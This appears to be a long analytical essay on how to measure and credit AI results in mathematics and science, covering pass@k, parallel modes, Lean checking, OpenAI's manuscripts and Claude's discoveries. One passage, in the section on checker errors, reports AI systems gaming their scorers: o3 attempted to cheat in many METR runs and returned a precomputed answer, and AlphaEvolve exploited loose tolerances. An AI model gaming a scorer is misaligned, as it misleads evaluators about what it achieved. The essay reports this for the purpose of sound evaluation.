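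Newer models gained less from splitting their allowance across several runs. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. This could be luck, since the test had only 12 problems, but Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench, which has 86. A model can learn from its dead ends during a long run, while separate short runs may all use up their allowance on the same dead end. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a theoretical model, in which parallel attempts work better when the correlation between their failures is 0 or 0.2, and longer thinking works better when it is 0.5 or 0.8.

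In the long runs, the model could also submit repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it wasn't. Even the 9-point gain depends on someone picking out the correct submission. Counting only the first or only the last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

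### The parallel modes on sale

AI companies now sell modes that sample several answers and select one. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses parallel computing. The customer sees only the selected answer, so the scores below count it as a failure when the system generates a correct answer but selects a wrong one.

| Single mode and parallel mode | Benchmark | Single | Parallel |
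| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro | BrowseComp | 84.4% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro | GDPval | 84.9% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and its ultra mode | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think | Humanity's Last Exam | 44.4% | 48.4% |

The GPT-5.5 figures come from OpenAI's launch announcement, and the Sol figures from Arcade, a software company. The gains are much smaller than the gap between pass@1 and pass@k in most of the experiments above. On BrowseComp, Pro made over a third fewer errors, perhaps because an obscure fact is hard to find but easy to confirm. Pro did slightly worse than the non-Pro model on GDPval, which compares a model's work with that of professionals, and GPT-5.4 Pro also scored a point below GPT-5.4. Extra attempts may help little when a task has no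 single right answer.

The ultra mode differs from plain repeated sampling. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a main agent divides the task among several others, which work at the same time, and then combines their results.

Google's comparison overstates what Deep Think's parallel mode adds because it compares Deep Think with an older model. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering* reports that Deep Think scored 48.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 37.5. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, they scored 84.6 and 31.1. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* also uses this older model as the baseline. But *Gemini Takes the Lead* (2026) reports that the upgraded Deep Think runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scores 44.4 percent on the exam by itself. So about 7 of the 11 points come from the newer model and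 only 4 from the parallel mode. The ARC-AGI-2 gap also combines the two effects.

### Equal attempts, equal tokens or equal money

Giving each system the same number of attempts is the easiest condition to check but the least useful, because one attempt can be a hundred times as long as another. Parallel modes make this problem worse. Google's *Model Evaluation* for Deep Think labels its scores pass@1, which is correct in that the system gives one answer, but each answer may draw on many lines of reasoning.

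Matching tokens is the right approach for experiments on a single model, such as comparing one long run with ten short ones. McFadyen and colleagues also recommend matched budgets for tracking progress from one generation of models to the next, over a wide range of budgets, since newer models often outperform older ones only at the larger budgets. Tokens are a poor unit for comparisons between companies because they differ in length and price, and a large model does far more computing per token than a small one.

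For someone choosing between products, the fairest comparison spends the same amount of money on each, including the cost of the tokens used to select an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Pro* lists prices of $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens. Digital Applied, a marketing firm, lists the ordinary GPT-5.5 at $5 and $30. Even if a Pro run bills for no more tokens than an ordinary run, it costs as much as six ordinary runs. GPT-5.5 Pro should therefore be compared with six runs of GPT-5.5 and a good method of choosing among them, a comparison the launch table does not include.

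A fair comparison uses the same selection rule for both systems, whatever the unit. Comparing one system's pass@k with another's single answer, as with the 56 and 43 percent on SWE-bench Lite, is fair only for showing that the weaker model can produce the answers. An unequal comparison can still be informative when the system with fewer attempts wins, as on SRE-Bench, where Astra scored 88.0 percent with one attempt and Sol scored 68.7 percent with four.

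### Is this just how a machine thinks?

Some people would say that comparisons don't need to adjust for any of this. Willison's *Deep Think in the Gemini app* quotes Google's comparison of parallel thinking with people "taking the time to explore different angles". A mathematician who discards many drafts before writing down a proof still gets full credit for it. A single long run also contains false starts, so it seems arbitrary to penalize a system for discarded ideas only when it produced them in parallel.

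This is a good defence of Deep Think and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each takes one question, chooses among its own attempts and returns one answer. Their scores therefore count as ordinary single-attempt scores for those systems, as long as the reader also learns the price.

The comparison with the mathematician doesn't work for pass@k, because the mathematician chose which proof to hand in, whereas pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt matches the answer key. At least one of Llama-3.2-1B's attempts was right on 88 percent of the MATH-500 problems, but a user who relied on its most common answer would have been right on only 45 percent. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that more sampling doesn't always solve this problem. If a model proposes several options equally often no matter which of them is bad, more proposals won't reveal the bad one, and the system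 needs other evidence, such as a test.

Separate attempts and longer thought aren't interchangeable either. The way McFadyen and colleagues divided the tokens affected results on TerminalBench, where Opus 4.6 did better with one long run but the six models together did better with ten short ones.

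## What does an outside checker add?

Voting and model judges often fail to select a correct attempt because they cannot confirm that it is correct. In some fields, a checker outside the model can do so. The most popular one for mathematics is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that every step of a formal proof is checked against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A system can use such a checker to choose among its attempts and to repair those that fail.

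### Propose, check, revise

Suppose a system has to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. Someone writes the claim in Lean, and the model generates a proof that treats even and odd numbers separately. For even n it writes n = 2k, so that n² + n = 2(2k² + k), and Lean accepts this. For odd n it writes n = 2k + 1 and states that n² + n = 2(2k² + 3k). Lean rejects that step and returns the equation it couldn't verify. The harness passes the error message to the model, which redoes the algebra and adds the missing 1 to get 2(2k² + 3k + 1). Lean accepts the whole proof, and the run ends.

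The model might have caught this slip by rereading its work, but the checker prevents the run from ending with a wrong proof. It also shows the model where to look, which matters much more in a proof with thousands of steps.

In a program search, the checker returns a score instead of a verdict. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works this way. One of its tasks was to fit 26 circles of any size into a square without overlaps, making the sum of their radii as large as possible. A person supplies two programs. The first produces some arrangement, and the second, the evaluator, rejects overlaps and adds up the radii. AlphaEvolve gives a Gemini model some of the best programs so far, with their scores, and asks for changes. It runs each changed program, scores the result and keeps the good ones for later prompts. The search raised the best known sum from 2.634 to 2.635.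 AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969.

### A price in attempts

A perfect checker can make a system that solves a problem in only one attempt out of 1,000 useful. The system needs 1,000 independent attempts on average, and 3,000 give it a 95 percent chance of success. An answer that passes the check is as trustworthy as one from a system that succeeds every time. Error messages can reduce the number of attempts, since the model doesn't have to start from scratch each time.

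As with a model judge, this works only if the checker almost never accepts a wrong answer. If *p* is the chance that an attempt is right, and *f* the chance that the checker accepts a wrong one, then

share of accepted answers that are right = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

assuming that the checker accepts every right answer. With one right attempt in 1,000, even a checker that accepts just 0.1 percent of wrong answers is wrong about half of what it accepts. The opposite error, rejecting a right answer, mostly costs extra attempts.

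In February, OpenAI attempted the ten research problems in First Proof without a formal check of its proofs. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that correctness on these problems is hard to establish without expert review. The company used exchanges between its internal model and ChatGPT to verify the proofs, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. After feedback from experts, it considered at least five of the ten likely to be correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

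### Training, testing and confirming

"The system used Lean" can mean three quite different things.

| When the checker runs | Example | What it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| During training | AlphaProof's practice problems | The model's weights, before the test begins |
| During the test | AlphaProof's proof search; AlphaEvolve's scoring | How many problems the system solves |
| After the answer is finished | OpenAI's ten proofs of August 2026 | How sure readers can be that the answer is right |

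Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was trained on millions of formal statements before the 2024 Olympiad. Whenever the proof checker Lean accepted a proof, training made the model more likely to produce similar steps. The resulting gains are part of the model. During the contest, a search program used the model to generate possible next steps, Lean carried them out and returned what remained to prove, and the search continued from the most promising positions. Only this use of the checker during the contest adds to performance at test time.

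During the contest, AlphaProof also generated variations of the hardest problems and trained on them, so its training and testing partly overlapped. After people translated the problems into Lean, it solved three of the six, taking up to three days on some. A companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold.

Since then, formal checking has been used less in the search for proofs and more to confirm them. In 2022, OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* described a model built to write Lean proofs, which solved two problems adapted from the Olympiad. By 2025, Scientific American reported, OpenAI was using a general-purpose reasoning model for the Olympiad's pages-long written proofs. Models also became good at translating finished proofs into Lean. Hales writes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about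 the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and half a million lines. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

For the ten results that OpenAI published in August, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model found the solutions, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model formalised the arguments in Lean afterwards. The Lean check itself therefore gave readers more confidence in the results but did not help find them. A late check could still contribute to a discovery if a failed formalisation sent the model back to look for another proof.

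### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The release also included the number of problems the company had given the model, which had been missing in August. It was about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

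Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI described 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases.

| Outcome | Problems | Share of about 4,000 tried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solution or progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Special cases only | about 100 | 2.5% |

OpenAI tried about 11 problems for each one on which it made some progress and 17 for each one it fully solved. Many problems have more than one manuscript, so the 18 percent from dividing the 722 manuscripts by 4,000 is not a success rate.

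One correct proof is enough to show that AI can do such work at all, so the denominator matters little for that question. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes earlier AI results in research mathematics as an "existence proof". But the denominator matters a great deal to a mathematician deciding whether to give the model a problem of her own.

She shouldn't simply expect a success rate of 9.3 percent, though, because OpenAI chose the problems and outsiders can't run the model on their own list. Famous problems don't seem to have been less likely to be solved. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the apparent solutions among the 500 problems that AI models ranked as most important. Even if OpenAI tried all 500, that is a success rate of 18 percent, compared with about 8 percent for the rest. Perhaps OpenAI used more computing on famous problems, or perhaps famous problems have more earlier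 work for a model to build on.

*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, most of them didn't need a person to steer the model through the proof. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so it is harder to know what the others contained. OpenAI may also have run the same prompt several times on some problems, in which case 9.3 percent is closer to a pass@k score than to pass@1.

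The yield also doesn't show how the other 3,600 or so problems ended. The model may have reported that it was stuck, or it may have written convincing but wrong proofs that somebody discarded. A user with no way to check the answer would have a very different experience in each case.

The only figure for the August success rate comes from a rumour. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, passed on a claim that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, or 2 percent. Even if that is right, the rise from 2 to 9 percent may not reflect progress, because the two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty.

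OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after publication. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one, as well as a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Within four days, 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4 percent, had needed repair or withdrawal, counting only the errors found by then.

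None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. About 45 percent of the manuscripts did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised more formalisations "as we obtain them". So Lean apparently came after the proof for much of the release, as in August. OpenAI hasn't made clear whether the model also used Lean while looking for proofs, or how much Lean contributed to its training.

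### When the checker is wrong

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement means the same as the question in English. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are natural numbers. The error is easy to miss: Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of this version, but a system asked to disprove it would succeed at once, and a careless reader might conclude that Fermat was wrong.

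Errors like this are a particular danger when a system tries thousands of problems. A misstatement can turn a hard problem into a trivial one, which the system will then solve, so misstated problems will make up a larger share of the solved problems than of the original list. Lean benchmarks have also contained misstated problems. Reservoir's *MiniF2F* describes a repaired version of one benchmark, whose maintainers removed all the false statements they knew of and strengthened many others to match the English.

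The October release gives a rough measure of a related gap. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Xena found that about 38, or 13 percent, had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never promised that the code would cover the main theorem of every paper. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives OpenAI's own count as 300 main results formalised among 719 manuscripts. The two counts aren't quite consistent, possibly because Xena counted theorems and OpenAI counted manuscripts.

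Some formal statements are far harder to check than others. One October result is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a definition from Mathlib, Lean's human-checked library, so an expert can read it in minutes. By contrast, the AI company Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

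The proof itself also needs checking. Lean lets an author leave a gap marked with the word "sorry", which produces only a warning, or add an unproved assumption as an axiom. Someone also has to run the code. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he declined to vouch for it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. This year, even Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step, turned out to have a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through. Such bugs are rare, and a mismatched statement is a more common risk.

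Software tests are much weaker than proof checkers, because they try a program on only some inputs, while a proof has to cover every case. In 2023 Jiawei Liu and colleagues added about 80 times as many tests to HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and GPT-4's score fell from 88.4 to 76.2 percent. In 2025 Michael Pradel and two colleagues examined patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified. They found that 7.8 percent of the patches were counted as correct even though they failed the project's own full test suite. These and other wrong patches that had passed inflated the systems' scores by about 6 percentage points.

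Tests can also reject working programs. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its models often failed. In February 2026, it reported that at least 59 percent of them had tests that rejected working solutions. That figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the problems most likely to have faulty tests.

An evaluator can also reward the wrong thing, and a search that tries thousands of changes is good at finding such flaws. When Tao and three colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in 2025, it sometimes exploited loose numerical tolerances, for instance by putting points almost on top of each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found similar behaviour in OpenAI's o3, which tried to cheat in 39 of 128 runs (about 30 percent) on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (under 1 percent) on a broader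 set of software tasks. The model could usually see the scoring code in the research tasks, which probably explains much of the difference. In one run, it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, and returned that.

### Search and understanding

The day after the October release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that nobody could tell what it meant. He wrote that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or just "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain". His complaint that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate isn't quite right, given the figure of 4,000. But he also asked a good question, which was whether the model had written its proofs in one go or revised them with Lean's help.

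The worry is that a checker can make up for poor judgement. If a system can try a thousand ideas and Lean rejects the bad ones, it may not need to understand why the good one works. On this view, a checked proof is more evidence of search than of understanding. Such a system would do badly in business or politics, where no program can check which of a thousand plans is right.

One reply is that people also rely on checks. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), the mathematician Mitchell Taylor describes using Lean to improve his own research, and nobody thinks he understands his papers any less for it. This shows that using a checker is compatible with understanding. But Taylor already has reasons to believe the arguments he checks in Lean, and the sceptic suspects that the model has no such reasons for its own, so the comparison doesn't settle the disagreement.

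The other reply, that enumeration alone could never find such proofs, is stronger. If a proof has 100 steps with only ten options at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible proofs, far too many for any computer to try. The October results also used surprisingly little computing. OpenAI puts the average at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between 1 and 20 million tokens. One of the papers is 62 pages long. At about 800 tokens a page, even 20 million tokens would cover only about 400 drafts of it, and 400 random tries would not find a proof like that, with or without Lean. Lucky counterexamples can't explain most of the results either, because counterexamples settled only 78 of the 372 problems.

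So the model must be good at choosing which ideas to try, which is a large part of what people call mathematical skill. But its ideas may not be new. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes Scientific American's warning that mathematicians would need months to determine whether the proofs contain important ideas or mostly recombine known techniques. A Lean certificate doesn't show whether a proof is original, because Lean accepts both original and derivative proofs.

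One of the proofs settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The first expert reactions to the proof were mixed. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found "a completely new bizarre code" at the centre of the proof, unlike the constructions specialists knew, which counts against the idea that the model only recombined old work. She also found the paper almost unreadable. It cited earlier results without explaining why they applied despite known impossibility theorems. When she asked GPT-6 Astra for a reasonable statement of what a key part of the construction achieves, it assembled one from claims scattered across the paper.

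## How much did people contribute?

OpenAI said that most of its October proofs came from a single prompt to a single agent. Other AI results have come from weeks of conversation between a model and an expert. Lean would accept either kind of proof, but someone without that expert's knowledge can expect to repeat only the first kind of result.

### Where people come in

The first human decision is usually which problem to attempt. This can be a large contribution, since it takes judgement to guess which open problems are within reach and worth solving. Someone may then restate the problem in a form that suits the system, for instance by splitting it into smaller claims. During the run, a person can supply an idea, choose between approaches, or stop the run if it isn't making progress. Afterwards, people select the results to report and write them up.

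Selection can be a lot of work. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on 700 open Erdős problems. Tony Feng and colleagues then graded 200 answers that survived automatic filtering. They judged 63 technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. A user with no mathematician to sort the 200 answers would also have been left with the 187 that were wrong or beside the point.

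The amount of time people spend on a run doesn't show how much they helped. Someone who clicks "approve" may just be giving the system access to a website, or may be committing it to one of several scientific hypotheses, and either takes a second.

### What a hint is worth

Information theory can measure how much a hint narrows a search. Choosing one of eight equally likely branches supplies three bits of information, because 2³ = 8. Suppose a proof requires ten such choices in a row, and only one sequence works. There are 8¹⁰ = 2³⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.07 billion. A mathematician who makes all ten choices supplies 30 bits, perhaps in ten short sentences. Without her, a system that chose at random, never repeated a sequence, and discovered only at the end whether each one worked would need about half a billion attempts on average.

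This assumes that the system has no idea which branch is best. More generally, if *p* is the chance that the system would have made the right choice by itself,

information in the hint = −log₂ *p* bits

If a system has a 90 percent chance of choosing correctly at each step, each hint is worth only 0.15 bits, and all ten are worth 1.5 bits. Without help, the system would make all ten choices correctly in about 35 percent of its runs. The same ten hints can therefore help one system only a little, even if another could not succeed without them.

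The value of the mathematician's help also depends on how soon the system can detect a mistake. If a checker flags each wrong branch immediately, the system can try the eight options in turn. That takes 4.5 tries per step on average, or 45 for the whole proof, so the mathematician saves it only about 35 tries.

Bits don't measure how hard a hint was to think of, so a lucky guess can supply as many bits as an insight that took years. The formula also breaks down when the system would never have had the idea itself. In that case *p* is zero and the hint is worth infinitely many bits, because no number of attempts could have replaced it.

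### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. It implies very precise estimates of how many prime numbers there are up to any given size. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions.

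Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem since childhood, and as a student he tried to learn every tool that might help. By his account, he set the direction at first. The proof derives from an argument by Stepanov, which proves a similar statement with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function is zero at a point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge had Claude work on combining two ideas in a simplified problem, then guided it to the corresponding situation in the real one. He had also recognised a method related to Stepanov's in a result from OpenAI.

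From there Claude increasingly took the lead and, Alpöge wrote, "far outpaced me near the finish line". His main example involves theta lifts, a technique for turning functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts (1,000 when X is a million), each of which imitated some of the missing multiplicity. Alpöge says he has little mastery of this area. He released the proof as Lean code before he fully understood it, because he thought a huge, unreadable paper would be inappropriate.

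In this account, Alpöge is candid about what he didn't know, but he works for the company that makes Claude, and he was looking back on about six weeks of confusing work. Claude put together the timeline. For the parts he understood least, Alpöge partly paraphrased Claude's own summary, so those parts are partly Claude's description of its own contribution.

His early guidance may have supplied many bits of information, but nobody can say how many without knowing how often Claude would have found the same setting by itself. He was also an unusually well-prepared collaborator, so the proof is only weak evidence that an average mathematician working with Claude could have done the same.

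Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show who contributed what. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes his check of the proof at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checking program found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems rely on. The hypothesis is therefore proved. But the files would have passed the same checks if Alpöge had typed every line himself, or if Claude had written them all after a one-line prompt. To find out who suggested each step, one needs the dated conversations and drafts.

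A proof can also be correct without anybody understanding it. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft of a readable account, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The draft reduced the hypothesis to thirteen technical statements but didn't fully prove any of them, relying on the Lean code for the missing parts of the proofs.

### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

The other case involved almost no conversation. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says its scientists gave "only high-level direction". The system has a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known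 gene-editing tool. Anthropic calls the system ART, and nobody knows what it does.

In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) reports from the preprint that Anthropic's team wrote one research brief asking Claude to search 1.9 billion protein clusters for unknown systems built around reverse transcriptases. Copies of Claude Mythos 5 then worked as agents for 21.5 hours, in 949 sessions, with nobody stepping in. One agent planned and carried out each task while another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. The agents collected about 200,000 enzyme clusters and filed 19 reports for people to read.

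One agent came across ART while reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme. It wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye", then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Anthropic's scientists later showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs, but they haven't shown that the enzyme is active.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disputes both the novelty of the discovery and how it came about. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), drawing partly on CNN's reporting, reports that he had kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. He called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as his. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, but finds it more plausible that the search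 involved much more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic said in September that it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't read them. Mestre's work is unpublished, so outsiders can't yet compare the two findings.

The agents used 215.6 million tokens, or about 270,000 pages at 800 tokens a page, so nobody could have read along and steered them closely. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues also report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats from the DNA itself. Existing search programs look for features specified in advance, so they miss other unusual features. If the transcripts are complete, an agent noticed the repeats without a person pointing them out.

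But people made important choices before the run. Yoon and colleagues chose reverse transcriptases as their test case, and note that in bacteria these enzymes often work with a partner protein and RNAs encoded nearby. ART broadly fits that description. "One research brief" could mean a single sentence or many pages of instructions on exactly where to look. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, said that such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field", and pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

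Finkelstein's description fits the project as a whole better than it fits the search, because spotting an unexpected pattern and deciding to pursue it is more than grunt work. By a rough count, the agents also did more of the selection. Narrowing 200,000 enzyme clusters to 19 reports takes about 13 bits of information, while picking one of the 19 takes about four. But this count leaves out the information the scientists supplied by choosing the enzyme family and writing the brief. An informative test would be to have someone with no training in biology write the brief and see whether the agents still found ART.

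### Grading autonomy

Several groups have proposed scales for claims like these. Tony Feng and colleagues suggest giving each mathematical result a letter for the AI's autonomy and a number for the result's importance. H means the work is primarily human, C means people and AI collaborated, and A means the AI worked essentially autonomously. The numbers run from 0 (negligible novelty) through 2 (publishable research) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough). Feng and colleagues also recommend publishing a "human-AI interaction card" that records the important exchanges behind a result.

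On this scale, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a C4. Claude may have done most of the technical work, but Alpöge's guidance was too substantial for an A. ART is harder to grade. By Anthropic's account, the 21.5-hour search deserves an A, but the whole project is a C because scientists chose the enzyme family, tested the result and wrote the paper. It would get at most a 2 for importance until someone finds out what the system does, although the scale wasn't designed for biology.

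The grade therefore depends on which point counts as the start of the project. The Riemann project might also get an A if it were counted from when Claude took over. C is also a very broad grade, covering both cases where a person supplied one idea and cases where a person wrote half the proof.

Other scales omit different things. K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang (2025) grade AI agents by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Anthropic's scientists were observers during the search, whereas Alpöge began as a collaborator and became more of an observer as the work went on. This scale describes supervision during a run well, but it doesn't cover who chose the problem. For biomedical research, Shanghua Gao and colleagues (2024) distinguish AI that serves as an assistant, a collaborator or a scientist. Both cases would probably fall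 between collaborator and scientist.

It is more informative to describe each stage separately. The table follows the accounts of Alpöge and Anthropic.

| Stage | Riemann hypothesis | ART |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the problem | Alpöge | Scientists chose the enzyme family |
| Restating it | Alpöge found the right setting, working with Claude | Scientists wrote the brief; agents divided it into tasks |
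| Supplying ideas | Both, with Claude ahead near the end | Agents, though Mestre suspects more human input |
| Picking lines of attack | Mostly Alpöge early on, Claude later | Agents |
| Stopping bad runs | Not described | No human input during the search |
| Selecting and writing up | Alpöge chose to release only Lean code | Agents filed 19 reports; scientists reviewed them, ran the tests and wrote the paper |

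### Comparing people, the system and both

Even a detailed description of who did what can't show whether the result would have happened anyway. To find out, researchers need an experiment in which people alone, the system alone, and people with the system attempt the same problems. Each group should have the same time limit, and graders shouldn't know which group an answer came from. People in the joint group should be as skilled as those working alone and must not have seen the problems before.

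Suppose people alone solve 30 of 100 problems, the system alone solves 50, and the two together solve 65. Adding people to the system gains 15 problems, and adding the system to people gains 35. If credit for the 65 solutions has to be divided, one convention is the Shapley value, which averages what each side solves alone and what it adds to the other. People then get credit for (30 + 15) ÷ 2 = 22.5 problems and the system for (50 + 35) ÷ 2 = 42.5.

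A team that solves 65 of 100 problems may not have collaborated. If the system alone solves 50, and people can solve 30 percent of the 50 it fails, people working separately from the system would add 15, bringing the total to 65. A team has to solve more than 65 before we can say that working together helped.

Researchers could use a log of interventions to find out which kinds of help mattered. The log should record the exact words of each intervention, when it happened, and what the system was about to do. Researchers could then restart the system many times from just before each hint and leave the hint out. If the system still makes the same choice in 45 of 50 reruns, the hint contributed about 0.15 bits of information, compared with about 5.6 bits if it makes that choice only once.

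Reruns would also work for a single famous result, where there is no set of 100 problems to compare. Researchers could take the version of Claude that Alpöge used, give it only the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and no web access, and then repeat the test with each of his suggestions added in turn. The reruns could be expensive, and if Claude failed every time without a suggestion, they would give only a lower limit on how much that suggestion helped.

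In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors using GPT-4 scored 76 percent, and doctors with only their usual resources scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it evidently made poor use of it.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found across 106 experiments that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Models have improved a lot since then, and most of the tasks were short decisions, not months of research. Still, the findings are a good reason not to assume that a person's involvement improved a result.

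In laboratory science, Anthropic came fairly close to this study design in August. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Claude designed small proteins to stick to 15 targets, and outside laboratories measured whether they did. Of 1,320 designs, 354 worked, or about 27 percent, compared with the 10 to 15 percent that Anthropic considers typical. For one target, RBX1, Claude Mythos Preview had a success rate of 40 percent, while entrants in a public competition had achieved 3.7 percent.

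Anthropic also listed what people did after the start. They approved requests such as network access, fixed infrastructure problems and ordered the finished designs from the laboratories. None of this was scientific guidance, but the opening prompt contained roughly 30,000 tokens (nearly 40 pages) of protein-design instructions, so much of the human contribution may have come before the start. The people-alone figure is also only a rough comparison, because the entrants didn't work under the same conditions. Claude could use up to 2,500 hours on high-end graphics processors for this target.

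People's choice of set-up may also have mattered. Mythos Preview's designs succeeded 26.7 percent of the time when it worked on all the targets in one session, and 35.1 percent of the time when people gave it a separate session for each target. But the separate sessions had a larger total computing allowance and included two extra targets, so the choice of set-up may not explain the whole gain.

Anthropic expects that experts working together with Claude would do even better, especially if they commented on intermediate results, but it didn't test this. That is plausible, since a specialist might notice a poor choice of binding site early. But the doctors in Goh's study were specialists too, and they scored lower with GPT-4 than GPT-4 did alone.

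## What did the result cost?

The cost of a result includes tokens, tools, retries and checks as well as expert help. The cost per attempt is the simplest figure to report, but someone who wants the work done usually cares more about the cost per success, which includes the attempts that failed. For example, OpenAI tried about 17 problems for each one its October manuscripts fully solved, so a full solution cost about 17 times as much as the average problem, not counting the cost of checking the proofs.

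### Cheap attempts and expensive checks

Suppose a user can tell when an attempt has failed and then tries again, and every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, whatever happened before. A success then takes 1 ÷ *p* attempts on average, or 2.5 for a system that succeeds 40 percent of the time. If an attempt costs *c* to run and *h* to check,

expected cost per success = (*c* + *h*) ÷ *p*

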